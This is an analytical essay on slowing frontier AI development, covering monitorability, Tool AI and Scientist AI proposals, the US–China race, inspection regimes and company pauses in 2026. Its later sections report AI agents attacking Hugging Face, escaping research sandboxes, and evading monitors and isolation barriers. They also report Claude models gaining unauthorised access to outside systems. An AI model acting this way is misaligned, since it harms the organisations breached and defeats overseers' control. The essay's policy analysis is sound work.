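Researchers don't yet know how large the tax will be for more capable models. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind OpenAI's results, reports that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability in the frontier models it studied. That doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's later warning that models have become harder to monitor, because the company has since trained newer models and reinforcement learning is only one possible cause.

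*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found only a weak and variable relationship between capability and monitorability in small open models. One of these models became highly monitorable after training on instruction-following, but its performance fell substantially. Making a model monitorable may therefore reduce its ability as well as require extra compute, although a result from such a small model is weak evidence about frontier models.

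Some designs might make written reasoning unnecessary. In latent reasoning, a model works through intermediate steps in internal numbers instead of words, which can save computation but leaves people with less to read. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) calls for research into how much such designs reduce monitorability, and whether hybrids could keep some of the reasoning visible. It also distinguishes models that tend to write out their reasoning from models that need to. The second kind is much safer to rely on, because a model that doesn't need to write out its reasoning could stop doing so when the reasoning would reveal a problem. A good test would therefore check whether a model can do dangerous tasks without writing out its reasoning.

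OpenAI has published many of its monitorability tests so that other developers can report their own results. That makes a shared standard more practical, but it also lets developers train for the tests.

Different limits can work against each other. A training ceiling favours small models that reason for a long time, which are easier to monitor. A requirement to serve customers gives companies a reason to make inference cheaper by shortening the reasoning or hiding it inside the model. A government that adopted the customer requirement would probably also need to test whether models can be monitored.

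### Tool AI

Aguirre argues that the worst dangers come from systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous all at once. He wants to deliberately redirect development toward "Tool AI" that lacks at least one of these properties. For example, a self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. Another system might be capable and general enough to answer difficult questions on any subject, but unable to act on its own.

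Aguirre's plan relies mainly on legal liability to influence what companies build, with compute ceilings as a backstop. If a system had all three properties, every company responsible for it would be liable for the harm it caused, even without being at fault, and executives could in some cases face criminal charges. Companies could avoid this stricter liability by showing that their system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. Aguirre hopes this would lead them not to build fully general autonomous systems until they could make them safe. He accepts that liability alone can't prevent large-scale disasters and would add licences, with the strictest requirements for the most capable systems.

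He also expects developers to combine limited components into larger systems. One component might search the scientific literature and another might design an experiment, and people could follow what passes between them. Building such a system takes more engineering than training one enormous network, so companies have little reason to do it while they can train the network. A compute ceiling would make this approach more attractive.

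Aguirre thinks people would lose "surprisingly little" under these limits. They would still have general systems at about human level and specialised systems far above it. He would rather give doctors and biologists powerful tools than replace them, though he admits cures for many diseases would take longer.

The main objection is that a capable tool is easy to turn into an agent. A developer can put a question-answering system in a loop, where ordinary software prompts it for the next step, carries out the answer and reports the result back. Aguirre concedes that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests training models that plan poorly or that avoid answering questions about what to do.

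Those suggestions would make the tools less useful, so competition would discourage them. Aguirre describes a chief executive whose competitors use AI to make faster and better decisions, and who ends up approving whatever the AI recommends. The chief executive would then be in charge in name only. Aguirre's plan has also become harder to carry out since he wrote it, because keeping AI passive now means taking away products that companies already use. He described most AI systems of the time as leaving the important decisions to people, but by mid-2026 OpenAI was running more than a thousand agents at once in a single test.

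A liability rule still seems better suited to this purpose than a compute ceiling, because it applies to autonomy directly. A ceiling of 10^27 FLOP restricts an autonomous hacker and a passive research assistant equally if they took the same compute to train.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, proposes building AI without goals instead of limiting its intelligence. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Scientist AI" with two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the available evidence, and an inference machine uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer is true. The system can predict what an agent would do without having goals of its own.

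The design depends on how the model is trained. Current models learn by imitating human writing, which may include human drives, and then by getting rewards for answers that people like. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes first rewriting the training data so that "X is true" becomes "this author claimed X" unless someone has measured or proved X. The model would have to work out which claims are true to explain why people made them. Developers would never reward it for the real-world effects of its answers, so training would give it no direct reason to manipulate anyone.

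The paper offers a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor anyway:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those that fit the training target equally well, before training favours any of them. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply this share. For illustration, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. This result holds only if C stays limited.

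The paper argues that R is tiny because serious harm would require many wrong predictions that fit together, and that C is small because training doesn't reward harmful consequences. The estimate of C is weaker, because training is very good at finding rare solutions and goal-directed reasoning might turn out to be a useful way to make predictions. The paper answers that training could then favour dangerous predictors only by accident. This is plausible, but researchers need to test it on real systems. The paper also specifies what rewriting the data must achieve, but doesn't give a finished method for doing it.

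The Scientist AI proposal doesn't set a capability level at which development should stop. Bengio and colleagues expect a Scientist AI to become more accurate and safer with more compute, and they hope it could help people build superintelligence safely. A low limit on training compute would therefore hinder their plan, although it might help Aguirre's specialised tools. LawZero, the non-profit where Bengio leads the research, received computing resources from Nvidia in July 2026. LawZero (2026) described them as essential for training and evaluating the main parts of Scientist AI at scale.

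People could also use a Scientist AI to check agents. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is trying to install a software patch. The predictor would forecast the consequences, and a separate layer of software would compare them with safety thresholds before allowing the installation. Bengio and colleagues say the predictor must be at least as capable as the agent it checks. If a government required such checks, agents could advance only as fast as predictors did.

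But Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone could turn a Scientist AI, like other AI tools, into an agent by repeatedly asking it how to achieve a goal, carrying out its answers and feeding it the results. They propose using another copy of the system to block dangerous questions and answers, and supporting this with laws and treaties. They also say that competition between companies and countries favors more autonomous AI, and that only global coordination can solve this.

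LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, because honesty supports both. That may be right about the predictor, but a company that wants work done still faces a trade-off, because an agent that doesn't wait for permission can do more work, faster. LawZero is now researching agents built on the predictor, and the paper's safety argument doesn't cover them. Such agents could still be better than today's, because their goals would be in software that people can inspect. Building them would also show how hard it is to offer a useful alternative to agents without eventually making agents too.

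### Differential technology development

In 2002, Nick Bostrom proposed slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them, which he called differential technological development. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, promoted a version called "d/acc", or defensive acceleration, in 2023. The idea concerns the order in which technologies arrive, so it doesn't specify one design for AI or a level at which AI should stop.

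The order matters because slowing everything equally may not help. Suppose AI will be able to design a dangerous virus in two years and a defence will take three, leaving people unprotected for a year. If governments halve the speed of AI progress, AI won't be able to design the virus for four years. A defence that doesn't depend on AI will still take three years, so it will be ready a year before it is needed. But if all the work on the defence depends on AI progress, it will take six years, and people will be unprotected for two.

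A limit works best when it doesn't restrict protective research or when it comes with extra money for that research. Aguirre wants the US government to pay for AI tools that rewrite existing software so that people can prove it is secure. He also wants the government to develop methods for proving that an AI system has a working off switch. Companies have weak incentives to do enough of this work because much of the benefit goes to people who aren't their customers.

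But protective technologies often have other uses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers, became the dominant method of alignment, but it also made chatbots much more useful and so encouraged companies to invest in larger ones. A system that can rewrite the world's critical software securely would be an excellent programmer, and could presumably also write the code to train its successor. Even a reliable guardrail could lead companies to give agents more freedom.

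Differential development therefore depends on who may use a tool and for what, as well as on which tools developers build. A government could pay for the software project and let security teams use the system, but forbid AI companies to use it for research on new models. The government would then need auditors to check how the companies used the system, as it would for a research lag.

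## Whether one party's restraint lowers the level the world reaches

If one company slows down, its competitors can take its customers, and if the United States slows down, China can continue. Opponents of pacing often conclude that restraint by one party affects who builds the most capable AI but not how capable AI becomes. Whether they are right depends on how fast the others would advance without the leader.

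### The American lead

Most estimates put Chinese models about half a year behind American ones. The AI Futures Project gives a range of 4 to 8 months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites Epoch AI's average of about seven months and adds two more, because American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*.

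Amodei broadly accepts this reasoning. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes his view that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead. He gives only a rough estimate of that lead. NDTV's *Anthropic CEO's Stark Warning About China* quotes him as saying that distillation can bring Chinese models "within a few months of the US frontier". Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026) reports that he also thinks tighter chip controls and better security could widen the lead over the next three to five years. A few months is much less than the extra year or two he hopes to spend on alignment, so his plan needs either a larger lead or an agreement with China.

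But a lead of a few months may allow a slowdown that lasts longer than that. The AI Futures Project estimates that if American progress stopped completely, China would take about a year to catch up.

### Why a slower leader slows its followers

China would need more time than the lead suggests because much of its progress comes from American work. ChinaTalk compares this to "drafting" in cycling, where a rider saves energy by staying close behind the leader. Chinese companies distil American models, read American research, and can buy the same specialised training data for much less by waiting a few months. Spies may also steal weights or methods. If the leader stops, followers soon run out of new things to copy.

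The Institute for Progress estimates that the top American companies have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, which should put them about 13 months ahead. That seems reasonable, since a 16-fold advantage equals a little over 12 months of growth if effective compute grows 15-fold a year. The institute thinks Chinese companies make up about half of the 13 months through distillation, which would explain the observed gap. The evidence for distillation's effect is thin and comes from sources such as DeepSeek's experiments with distilling its R1 model.

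If these figures are right, China, working entirely on its own, would reach today's American level in about 13 months, or somewhat sooner because of what it has already copied. That is close to the AI Futures Project's estimate of a year.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, describes the follower's speed with an equation:

speed = a + δ × G

Here a is the follower's progress from its own research, G is the capability gap, and δ is the fraction of the gap that copying closes each month. If the leader halts, and the follower's own research continues at a constant speed, it catches up after:

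catch-up time = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

Suppose the follower is six months behind and 80% of its progress comes from copying. When the gap has halved, the follower gets half as much from copying and moves at 60% of its original speed. When only a tenth of the gap remains, it moves at 28%. It takes about 12 months to catch up.

Gan chose his inputs to match the AI Futures Project's estimates, so his model shows how a six-month lead could provide a year's room but doesn't confirm that it would. The share that comes from copying is also sensitive to the lead, since the same 12-month catch-up would require a share of 94% with a 4-month lead and 58% with an 8-month lead.

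In the model, if the United States stopped permanently at Automated Coder, the world's best AI would not improve for a year while China caught up. Given equally capable AI, China's own research would run at about 13% of full American speed. By Gan's equations, China would reach Top-expert-dominating AI about 48 months after the American halt, compared with 18 months for the United States at full speed. So one country's restraint could delay that level by two and a half years, though it wouldn't prevent it.

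A permanent halt by American developers would give China the lead, but a slowdown would not necessarily do so. In the same scenario, American developers could stay ahead indefinitely while using 0.86% of their compute for capability research, but their lead would shrink, leaving less time for any later slowdown.

Gan finds that a 12-month American pause with safety research reduces the chance of a catastrophe anywhere from 80% to 29%. A joint pause of the same length reduces it only slightly further, to 27%. But a monthly risk ceiling or a research lag raises the global risk even though it lowers the risk from American AI. Both slow the United States most at high capability levels, where China can then catch up having done less safety research.

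These results assume that the first country to finish development somehow ends the danger from the other's AI. If China's development continues regardless, even a joint pause of 24 months leaves the risk at 79%. The claim that American restraint makes the world safer therefore depends heavily on whether the country that finishes first can end that danger.

The effect of a slowdown also depends on what it leaves for others to copy. ChinaTalk expects that if American companies kept new models private for longer, they would keep their lead and might widen it, because Chinese companies would have fewer models to distil. The AI Futures Project's nine-month research lag could have the opposite effect, because a Chinese company that distilled a new American model could use the result in its research immediately, while the American developer had to wait.

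### The case that China would catch up anyway

China has narrowed the gap despite American restrictions on chips. Kumari cites Fortune's reporting that Chinese companies have found ways to make their models use less computation. Some of these models can handle about 75% of the engineering tasks tracked by Larridin, a measurement firm, at about a fifth of the cost of American models. If China can do so much with few chips, it might not need American models for long.

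This is good evidence that Chinese models are efficient, but weaker evidence that China could lead. In the same data, American models kept their advantage on the hardest tasks. ChinaTalk adds that American companies can adopt Chinese efficiency methods, and that companies with more compute can run more experiments to find their own.

Qian thinks most other supposed Chinese advantages matter little for pacing. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks the advanced chips needed to use the extra power for AI. Of 100 top Chinese-born AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025. The Decoder reports in *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* that Anthropic, which has an interest in the matter, cites an analysis that Huawei would have only 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2%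 in 2027.

The bigger worry is that China's dependence on American work may not last. In Gan's model, a follower with as much compute as the leader would close a six-month gap in 4.4 months instead of 12. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that China is trying to make all its own chips, and that its companies can already rent American ones in Southeast Asian data centres. A Chinese company might also copy a model good enough to automate its research, and then have much less need to copy the next one.

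American companies are trying to stop the copying. Anthropic says that by hiding its models' full reasoning and blocking suspicious users, it may have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%. But ChinaTalk points out that Chinese companies can still train on a coding agent's actions, which remain visible even when its reasoning is hidden. In September 2026, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a campaign of 151 million exchanges with Anthropic's models, aimed at software engineering and long tasks.

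If these defences worked, the American lead would grow, but a slowdown in the United States would do less to slow China. Some Chinese executives want to rely less on copying anyway. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, one reason was that copying could keep closing the gap but would make it hard to get ahead.

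On balance, the evidence favors a slowdown of several months over the claim that every month counts. It doesn't support a unilateral slowdown of several years, because the estimates of China's dependence describe the present and could be outdated well before it ended.

More data may not settle the argument. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would make them comfortable with pacing, nobody had a clear answer. A larger lead could also be dangerous. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that China's leaders might attack Taiwan or try to disrupt American AI if they thought American companies were close to AGI.

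### A race between companies

American companies also worry about one another. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three of them from Automated Coder to Top-expert-dominating AI. Each chooses a fixed share of its compute to use for capability research and puts 5% into safety. A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, one company wins a commercial prize worth half of the industry's value. A company that finishes a year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with 33% if all three finish together.

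A company accepts another month of delay only if this lowers the cumulative hazard enough. For a company in the race, the minimum reduction is:

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of companies, and r (0.25%) is the share of value they lose by waiting a month. The first term multiplies the two because a company that slows down alone removes only its own share of the industry's hazard. In the second term, which represents the prize, κ (0.075) measures how much a month's head start improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of the total value, which is half. The terms add up to 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month.

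A rule that slows every company equally doesn't change who wins, so an industry that chose such a rule would accept a month of delay to reduce the hazard by just 0.25%. The table shows how much difference this makes.

| Situation | Compute used for capability research | Months of development | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies racing | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
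| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 15 | 81% |
| Three companies, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |

One company achieves little by slowing down alone. Gan's formula gives a 75% chance of catastrophe if all three companies race and 6% if all three slow to the pace of the common rule. If only one slows to that pace and its rivals don't react, the chance is 61%. The rivals in his model do slow somewhat in response to a large cut, so the model's figure is lower than 61%, but they don't slow to the common rule's pace. Their AI models would still reach the highest level long before the careful company's did.

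Gan assumed the 18 months by setting κ at the value that makes three companies race at that speed. The 69 months is also less realistic than it looks, because companies in the model get no value from serving customers and face no foreign competitor. Since China is about a year from catching up, the row with at most 12 months' delay is a better guide to what an American rule could achieve alone.

The prize matters a great deal, but Gan can't give its exact share of the added risk because that share depends on which change he makes first. If he removes the prize first, it explains 91% of the difference in risk between the race and the common rule. If he first makes each company count all the hazard from its own research, the prize explains only 39%. By his equations, companies that put the full-speed risk below about 12% would race at least as fast without a prize, out of impatience alone.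 The medians in the surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites elsewhere are lower, at 5 to 10%.

Safety requirements wouldn't necessarily slow the race. When Gan raises the share of compute every company devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, they put all the rest into capability research. The risk falls to 54%, but it would fall further if they kept their old speed. He expects the same problem with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI.

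In the model, publishing every advance immediately would end the race between companies, because none could get ahead. But it would also give China the advances, which could make competition between countries worse.

Amodei thinks competition can also spread good behaviour. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down about it. He says those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice once a few recruits have done this. Gan's model leaves out this effect, which is plausible for practices that cost little. It is less convincing for slower development, because a company that slowed down could lose customers as well as gain recruits.

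### Competition law

The companies in Gan's model would all expect to benefit from an agreement to slow down, but American law might forbid it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and competitors who agree to delay better products are fairly obviously restraining trade. Gan defines the common rule as the pace that maximises the companies' joint value, without counting customers' losses, which is roughly the pace a cartel would choose.

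In a close precedent, the US Justice Department sued the main American carmakers in 1969 for conspiring to hold back the development of pollution controls, and the companies settled. The carmakers wanted to avoid a safety measure, whereas AI companies would be slowing down to make their products safer. But courts are wary of that defence too. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a society of engineers' defence that competition on price would lead to dangerous buildings, because it would not accept that competition itself was unreasonable.

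A company may still slow down on its own, as Anthropic has, and others may independently follow its example. Companies also have more room to agree on safety standards than on release dates or limits to research. The boundary isn't always clear, because a standard strict enough to make development safer may also delay products.

Amodei acknowledges that some of the most useful coordination would be "legally challenging" and need government support. Congress could require the slowdown, so that companies would be obeying a law instead of making a deal. The Defense Production Act offers a defence against antitrust claims for some government-sponsored voluntary agreements. Both routes depend on the government wanting companies to slow down.

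### Agreements between states

Because no legislature can impose a common rule on both the United States and China, they would need an agreement that each government prefers to keep.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement would have the two countries lead a coalition that keeps training below fixed compute limits, tracks chips and restricts research. Scher and colleagues think this could work technically if governments adopted it soon, but they acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist yet.

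*AI 2040: Plan A* (AI Futures Project, 2026) proposes a later halt. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They pause development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and resume it in 2040. Each side declares its compute, inspectors count the chips, and developers train models only in audited clusters and publish their research.

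Plan A would give people far more capable AI than MIRI's draft would, including for safety research. It would also mean living for years with models much more dangerous than today's. If the agreement failed during the pause, both countries would already have AI that could do the research for the next step, and many chips to run it on.

The AI Futures Project proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" to deal with those stored-up chips. The name, which comes from nuclear deterrence, suggests that if the agreement collapses, each side loses its chips instead of using them to race. This would remove much of the reward for breaking the agreement. But each government would have to believe the threat and accept that a false alarm could destroy computers its economy relied on. The plan would also make hidden chips more valuable, since they might be the only ones left.

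Amodei considers narrower agreements more realistic than a broad limit on AI progress, which he thinks would be much harder because a country could gain so much by cheating. According to Kumari, he suggests starting with a ban on certain dangerous uses of AI, then shared tests for acute risks, a global standards body, and perhaps limits on the speed of recursive self-improvement. He wants any agreement to have strong verification or be narrow enough that a violation wouldn't bring a decisive military advantage.

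### What inspectors can check

Inspectors can count chips at declared data centres and tell training from inference, but this is harder between countries than within one. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors inside American companies would be enough for domestic rules. The auditors could add software checks, such as zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove that it ran a permitted program without revealing the program's secrets.

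A government could tamper with chips before they reach the data centre, which a company probably wouldn't do. Inspectors would then need hardware they could trust, including devices that record network traffic between chips. This traffic helps show whether the chips are training a large model, because they exchange much more data when doing that than when answering customers' questions. The AI Futures Project also suggests modifying data centres so that they can run models but not train them. It says somebody has to develop this equipment before an agreement, because otherwise countries might have to switch off most of their chips until it was ready.

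Inspecting declared sites cannot rule out secret research, hidden copies of a model's weights, or "dark compute", the chips that a country never declared. To detect these, governments would have to rely on intelligence work and whistleblowers, which would not give them the near-certainty of counting chips in a known building.

Inspection can also expose secrets. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because the transparency needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. An inspector who can tell exactly what a cluster is doing may also learn how to copy it or where to attack it.

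### Why agreements get harder to keep

Even good inspectors have to find a violation while there is still time to respond. Gan calculates how long an agreement could last under this condition, using a game in which each country either keeps to a pause or secretly continues development. He gives these outcomes illustrative values:

| Outcome | Value to a country |
|---|---|
| It cheats and the other doesn't respond in time | 3.2 |
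| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It pauses while the other cheats | 0.6 |

Without inspections, each country does better by cheating whatever the other does, so both race and get 1.0 instead of 2.5. With inspections, a cheater who is caught in time gets only 1.0, because the other country starts racing too. If inspectors find violations at an average rate of m a month, and the response must come within w months, then:

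chance of catching a cheater in time = 1 − e^(−mw)

Cheating stops being worthwhile when this chance reaches about 32%. Gan estimates that China would need 12 months to reach the frozen American frontier, so at first inspectors would only need to detect cheating at a rate of once every 31 months. But a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times out of three, so a government that regarded the first successful violation as a disaster would want far more inspection.

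Countries will pay no more for inspections than they gain by cooperating. With Gan's costs, that limits them to one finding every 18 months. That rate deters cheating only if there are at least 6.9 months to respond.

The time to respond to a secret programme shrinks during the pause because both countries keep adding chips. A programme that began after one year would need 8.6 months to catch up, and one that began after two years would need 5.7 months. The agreement stops being sustainable at month 18.9. If inspections cost half as much, it could last until month 31.8, but if they cost twice as much, it couldn't work even at the start. If both countries also did equal, verified safety research, it could last until month 25.5, because cooperation would be worth more to each.

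None of these comes near the five years that Plan A's pause is supposed to last. The comparison isn't exact, because Gan's pause begins at Automated Coder and Plan A's at a much higher level. He also has no evidence for several of the values he assigns to the countries. His equations are most useful for showing that cheaper inspections would help, and so would limiting the growth of compute, because that growth shortens the time to respond.

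He also assumes that a temporary lead is decisive. If China cheated from the start of a 36-month pause and the United States did nothing until the pause ended, China would pass the frozen frontier, but the United States would still reach Top-expert-dominating AI first. So China would benefit from cheating only if it could use its lead before then, for example in a war.

Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips a cheater has to hide, as Barnett points out in *The Closing Window*. Satellites can reliably detect sites with 10,000 or more H100s. If a dangerous training run needs 100,000 today, it could shrink below that threshold in seven months to a little over two years, depending on how fast algorithms improve.

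The two trends compound. In Gan's scenario compute quadruples each year, so with threefold algorithmic progress, a run that needs 1% of the world's chips now would need 0.08% a year later. Inspectors would have to account for chips 12 times more precisely to keep the same protection. This is a strong argument for registering chips early, even for governments that don't yet want to limit how they are used.

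### What the two governments want

President Trump opposes slowing down. Kumari reports him saying that "whoever wins AI wins" and that the United States must keep its advantage. His policy toward China is more cautious than his rhetoric. According to NDTV, he kept export controls on the most advanced chips but was willing to sell China Nvidia's H200s, which Beijing has avoided in order to build up its own industry. His government also held back from imposing sanctions over distillation, although one of its officials publicly accused the Chinese company Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model. American officials have to consider that China could restrict exports of the rare earths American weapons makers need.

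Chinese reactions to Amodei's proposal were hostile. The Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, called it an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The hostility is understandable, since Amodei asks China to cooperate on safety while asking the United States to deny China chips and keep as large a lead as possible.

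The two governments have nevertheless started to talk. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* reports that after Xi Jinping visited the White House in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November. China's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). An incident channel could help keep a repeat of the Hugging Face attack from becoming an international crisis, but it doesn't limit what either country may build.

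In his November essay, Amodei praised the incident hotline and again urged the United States to seek coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". Those aims could conflict. Export controls may give the United States more time to slow down alone, but they also give China a reason to see any proposed limit as another attempt to keep it behind.

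## What happened when companies slowed down

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily paused or delayed parts of their work in the second half of 2026. These cases are the best evidence so far of how a slowdown works in practice, but they were too short to show much about its effect on capability.

### OpenAI's August pause

OpenAI had two main reasons to slow down in August: its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and early tests suggested that Astra, then unreleased, might be dangerously good at hacking. On 7 August the company said it couldn't rule out "critical" cyber capabilities and would slow work on Astra until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

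OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that immediately after the attack, the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then checked each kind of work separately before restarting it. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for deployment, and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Smaller training runs and product work continued, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

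OpenAI announced the two-week pause on 18 August, after it had ended. The largest run stayed on hold while the company used smaller ones to test its safeguards and look for evidence that its models behaved as intended. OpenAI didn't say how much evidence would be enough. It restarted the run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*, and began releasing Astra in September.

Forlini writes that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety. The company's Preparedness Framework had committed it to pausing if a model reached the Critical threshold, so the episode could be evidence that such policies work. But it is hard to know whether the policy alone would have led to a pause, because the first restrictions came straight after the attack, before the announcement about Astra. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically",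 though in its written statement it gave the attack as one of the reasons for them.

### OpenAI's September pause

In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI contained the incident and then paused training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models. This pause was broader than the one in August but shorter. It lasted 11 days, until 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

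Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. Some escaped, moved between systems and reached the internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services. They also found ways to communicate across barriers meant to keep them apart, as the agents in the July attack had done. OpenAI fixed the flaws it knew about and improved its systems for monitoring agents and shutting them down.

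This restart had a clearer basis than the one in August, because OpenAI ran a test that could fail and fixed what failed. But OpenAI both designed the test and judged the result. It concluded that agents had no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. Routes that are harder to exploit may remain, and a more capable model might be able to use them.

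OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks after it happened, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A competitor deciding whether to slow down too would have needed to know much sooner.

### The release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, during the same pause, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns among its researchers. The company said it had to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI confirmed in November that it had held the model back, and accepted that such decisions slow its releases.

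OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so its customers waited only weeks for a better model.

Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra limited what the public could use, but unlike a pause in training, it didn't limit the highest capability in existence, because OpenAI had already built the model. The decision protected people from customers' misuse of the model and from mistakes it might make while working for them. It gave less protection against theft of the model or against what the model might do inside OpenAI.

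### Anthropic's summer pause

Anthropic's first slowdown also followed break-ins by its own models. The company reviewed 141,000 test runs and reported on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. A mistake in another company's test environment had left the models connected to the internet. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests, where testers had deliberately given it internet access.

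Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security and two problems with the models themselves, "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. For example, Mythos 5 kept believing it was in a simulation after seeing evidence that it was on the real internet (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). Better isolation would address the poor security but not the two problems with the models.

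Anthropic stopped external cybersecurity tests of its models and briefly stopped its internal ones. For several weeks it also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments, simulated workplaces where a model practises tasks. By 31 August the external tests and most of the training had resumed. Some environments stayed closed until staff could check them by hand or update a new safety filter, according to the Russian-language report *Anthropic остановила кибериспытания Claude после несанкционированных действий моделей* (2026). When the filter detects an attempt to probe the environment aggressively or reach the internet without permission, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

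Restarting one environment at a time makes sense, because a harmless mathematics exercise can resume while a hacking exercise is still being repaired. It also means the pause had no single end date and probably delayed progress by much less than several weeks.

*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company had earlier said it wouldn't need to pause if people followed its safety guardrails. The summer's events don't disprove this, since Anthropic admits that its security failed, but they show that such an assurance is worth little when it depends on nobody making a mistake.

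### Anthropic's delay of its next model

Roon, a pseudonymous commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, welcomed the summer pauses but hoped that companies would act before a loss of control next time. Anthropic came closer to this when it delayed its next model's pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to Amodei, no incident had prompted the delay.

The delay doesn't affect the Claude models that customers already use, Rojas reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026). Smaller-scale research has continued, and Amodei says that research will make up for some of the lost time but by no means all, according to UA.News.

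Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, although it had continued to update its Mythos and Fable models in the preceding months. It postponed the full internal use of one frontier model as well, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*. Postponing internal use protects against dangers that delaying public release doesn't, because a company's own staff are usually the first to give a new model important work.

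Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (reprinted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). By that standard the pause is a real sacrifice, but it is short compared with the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to spend on alignment.

If Amodei isn't satisfied with Anthropic's progress on security by January, the company will extend the delay. This is better than a fixed date because it gives Anthropic a reason to finish the work. But Amodei hasn't given a measurable standard outsiders could use to judge whether Anthropic is restarting too soon.

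### What competitors did

Other companies kept releasing models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's pause (Reuters, *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026). Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, the day before the pause ended (9to5Google, *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*, 2026). Freedom Bunker counted four Gemini 4 models that Google released between mid-October and 18 November. By then, Anthropic was delaying its next model.

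These releases show that one company's pause doesn't stop the industry, but they aren't evidence that competitors sped up to take advantage. Companies need months to train and test a model, so all of these models would probably have come out at about the same time anyway. A competitor could respond to a pause by moving chips or staff into research, but outsiders wouldn't see this until much later.

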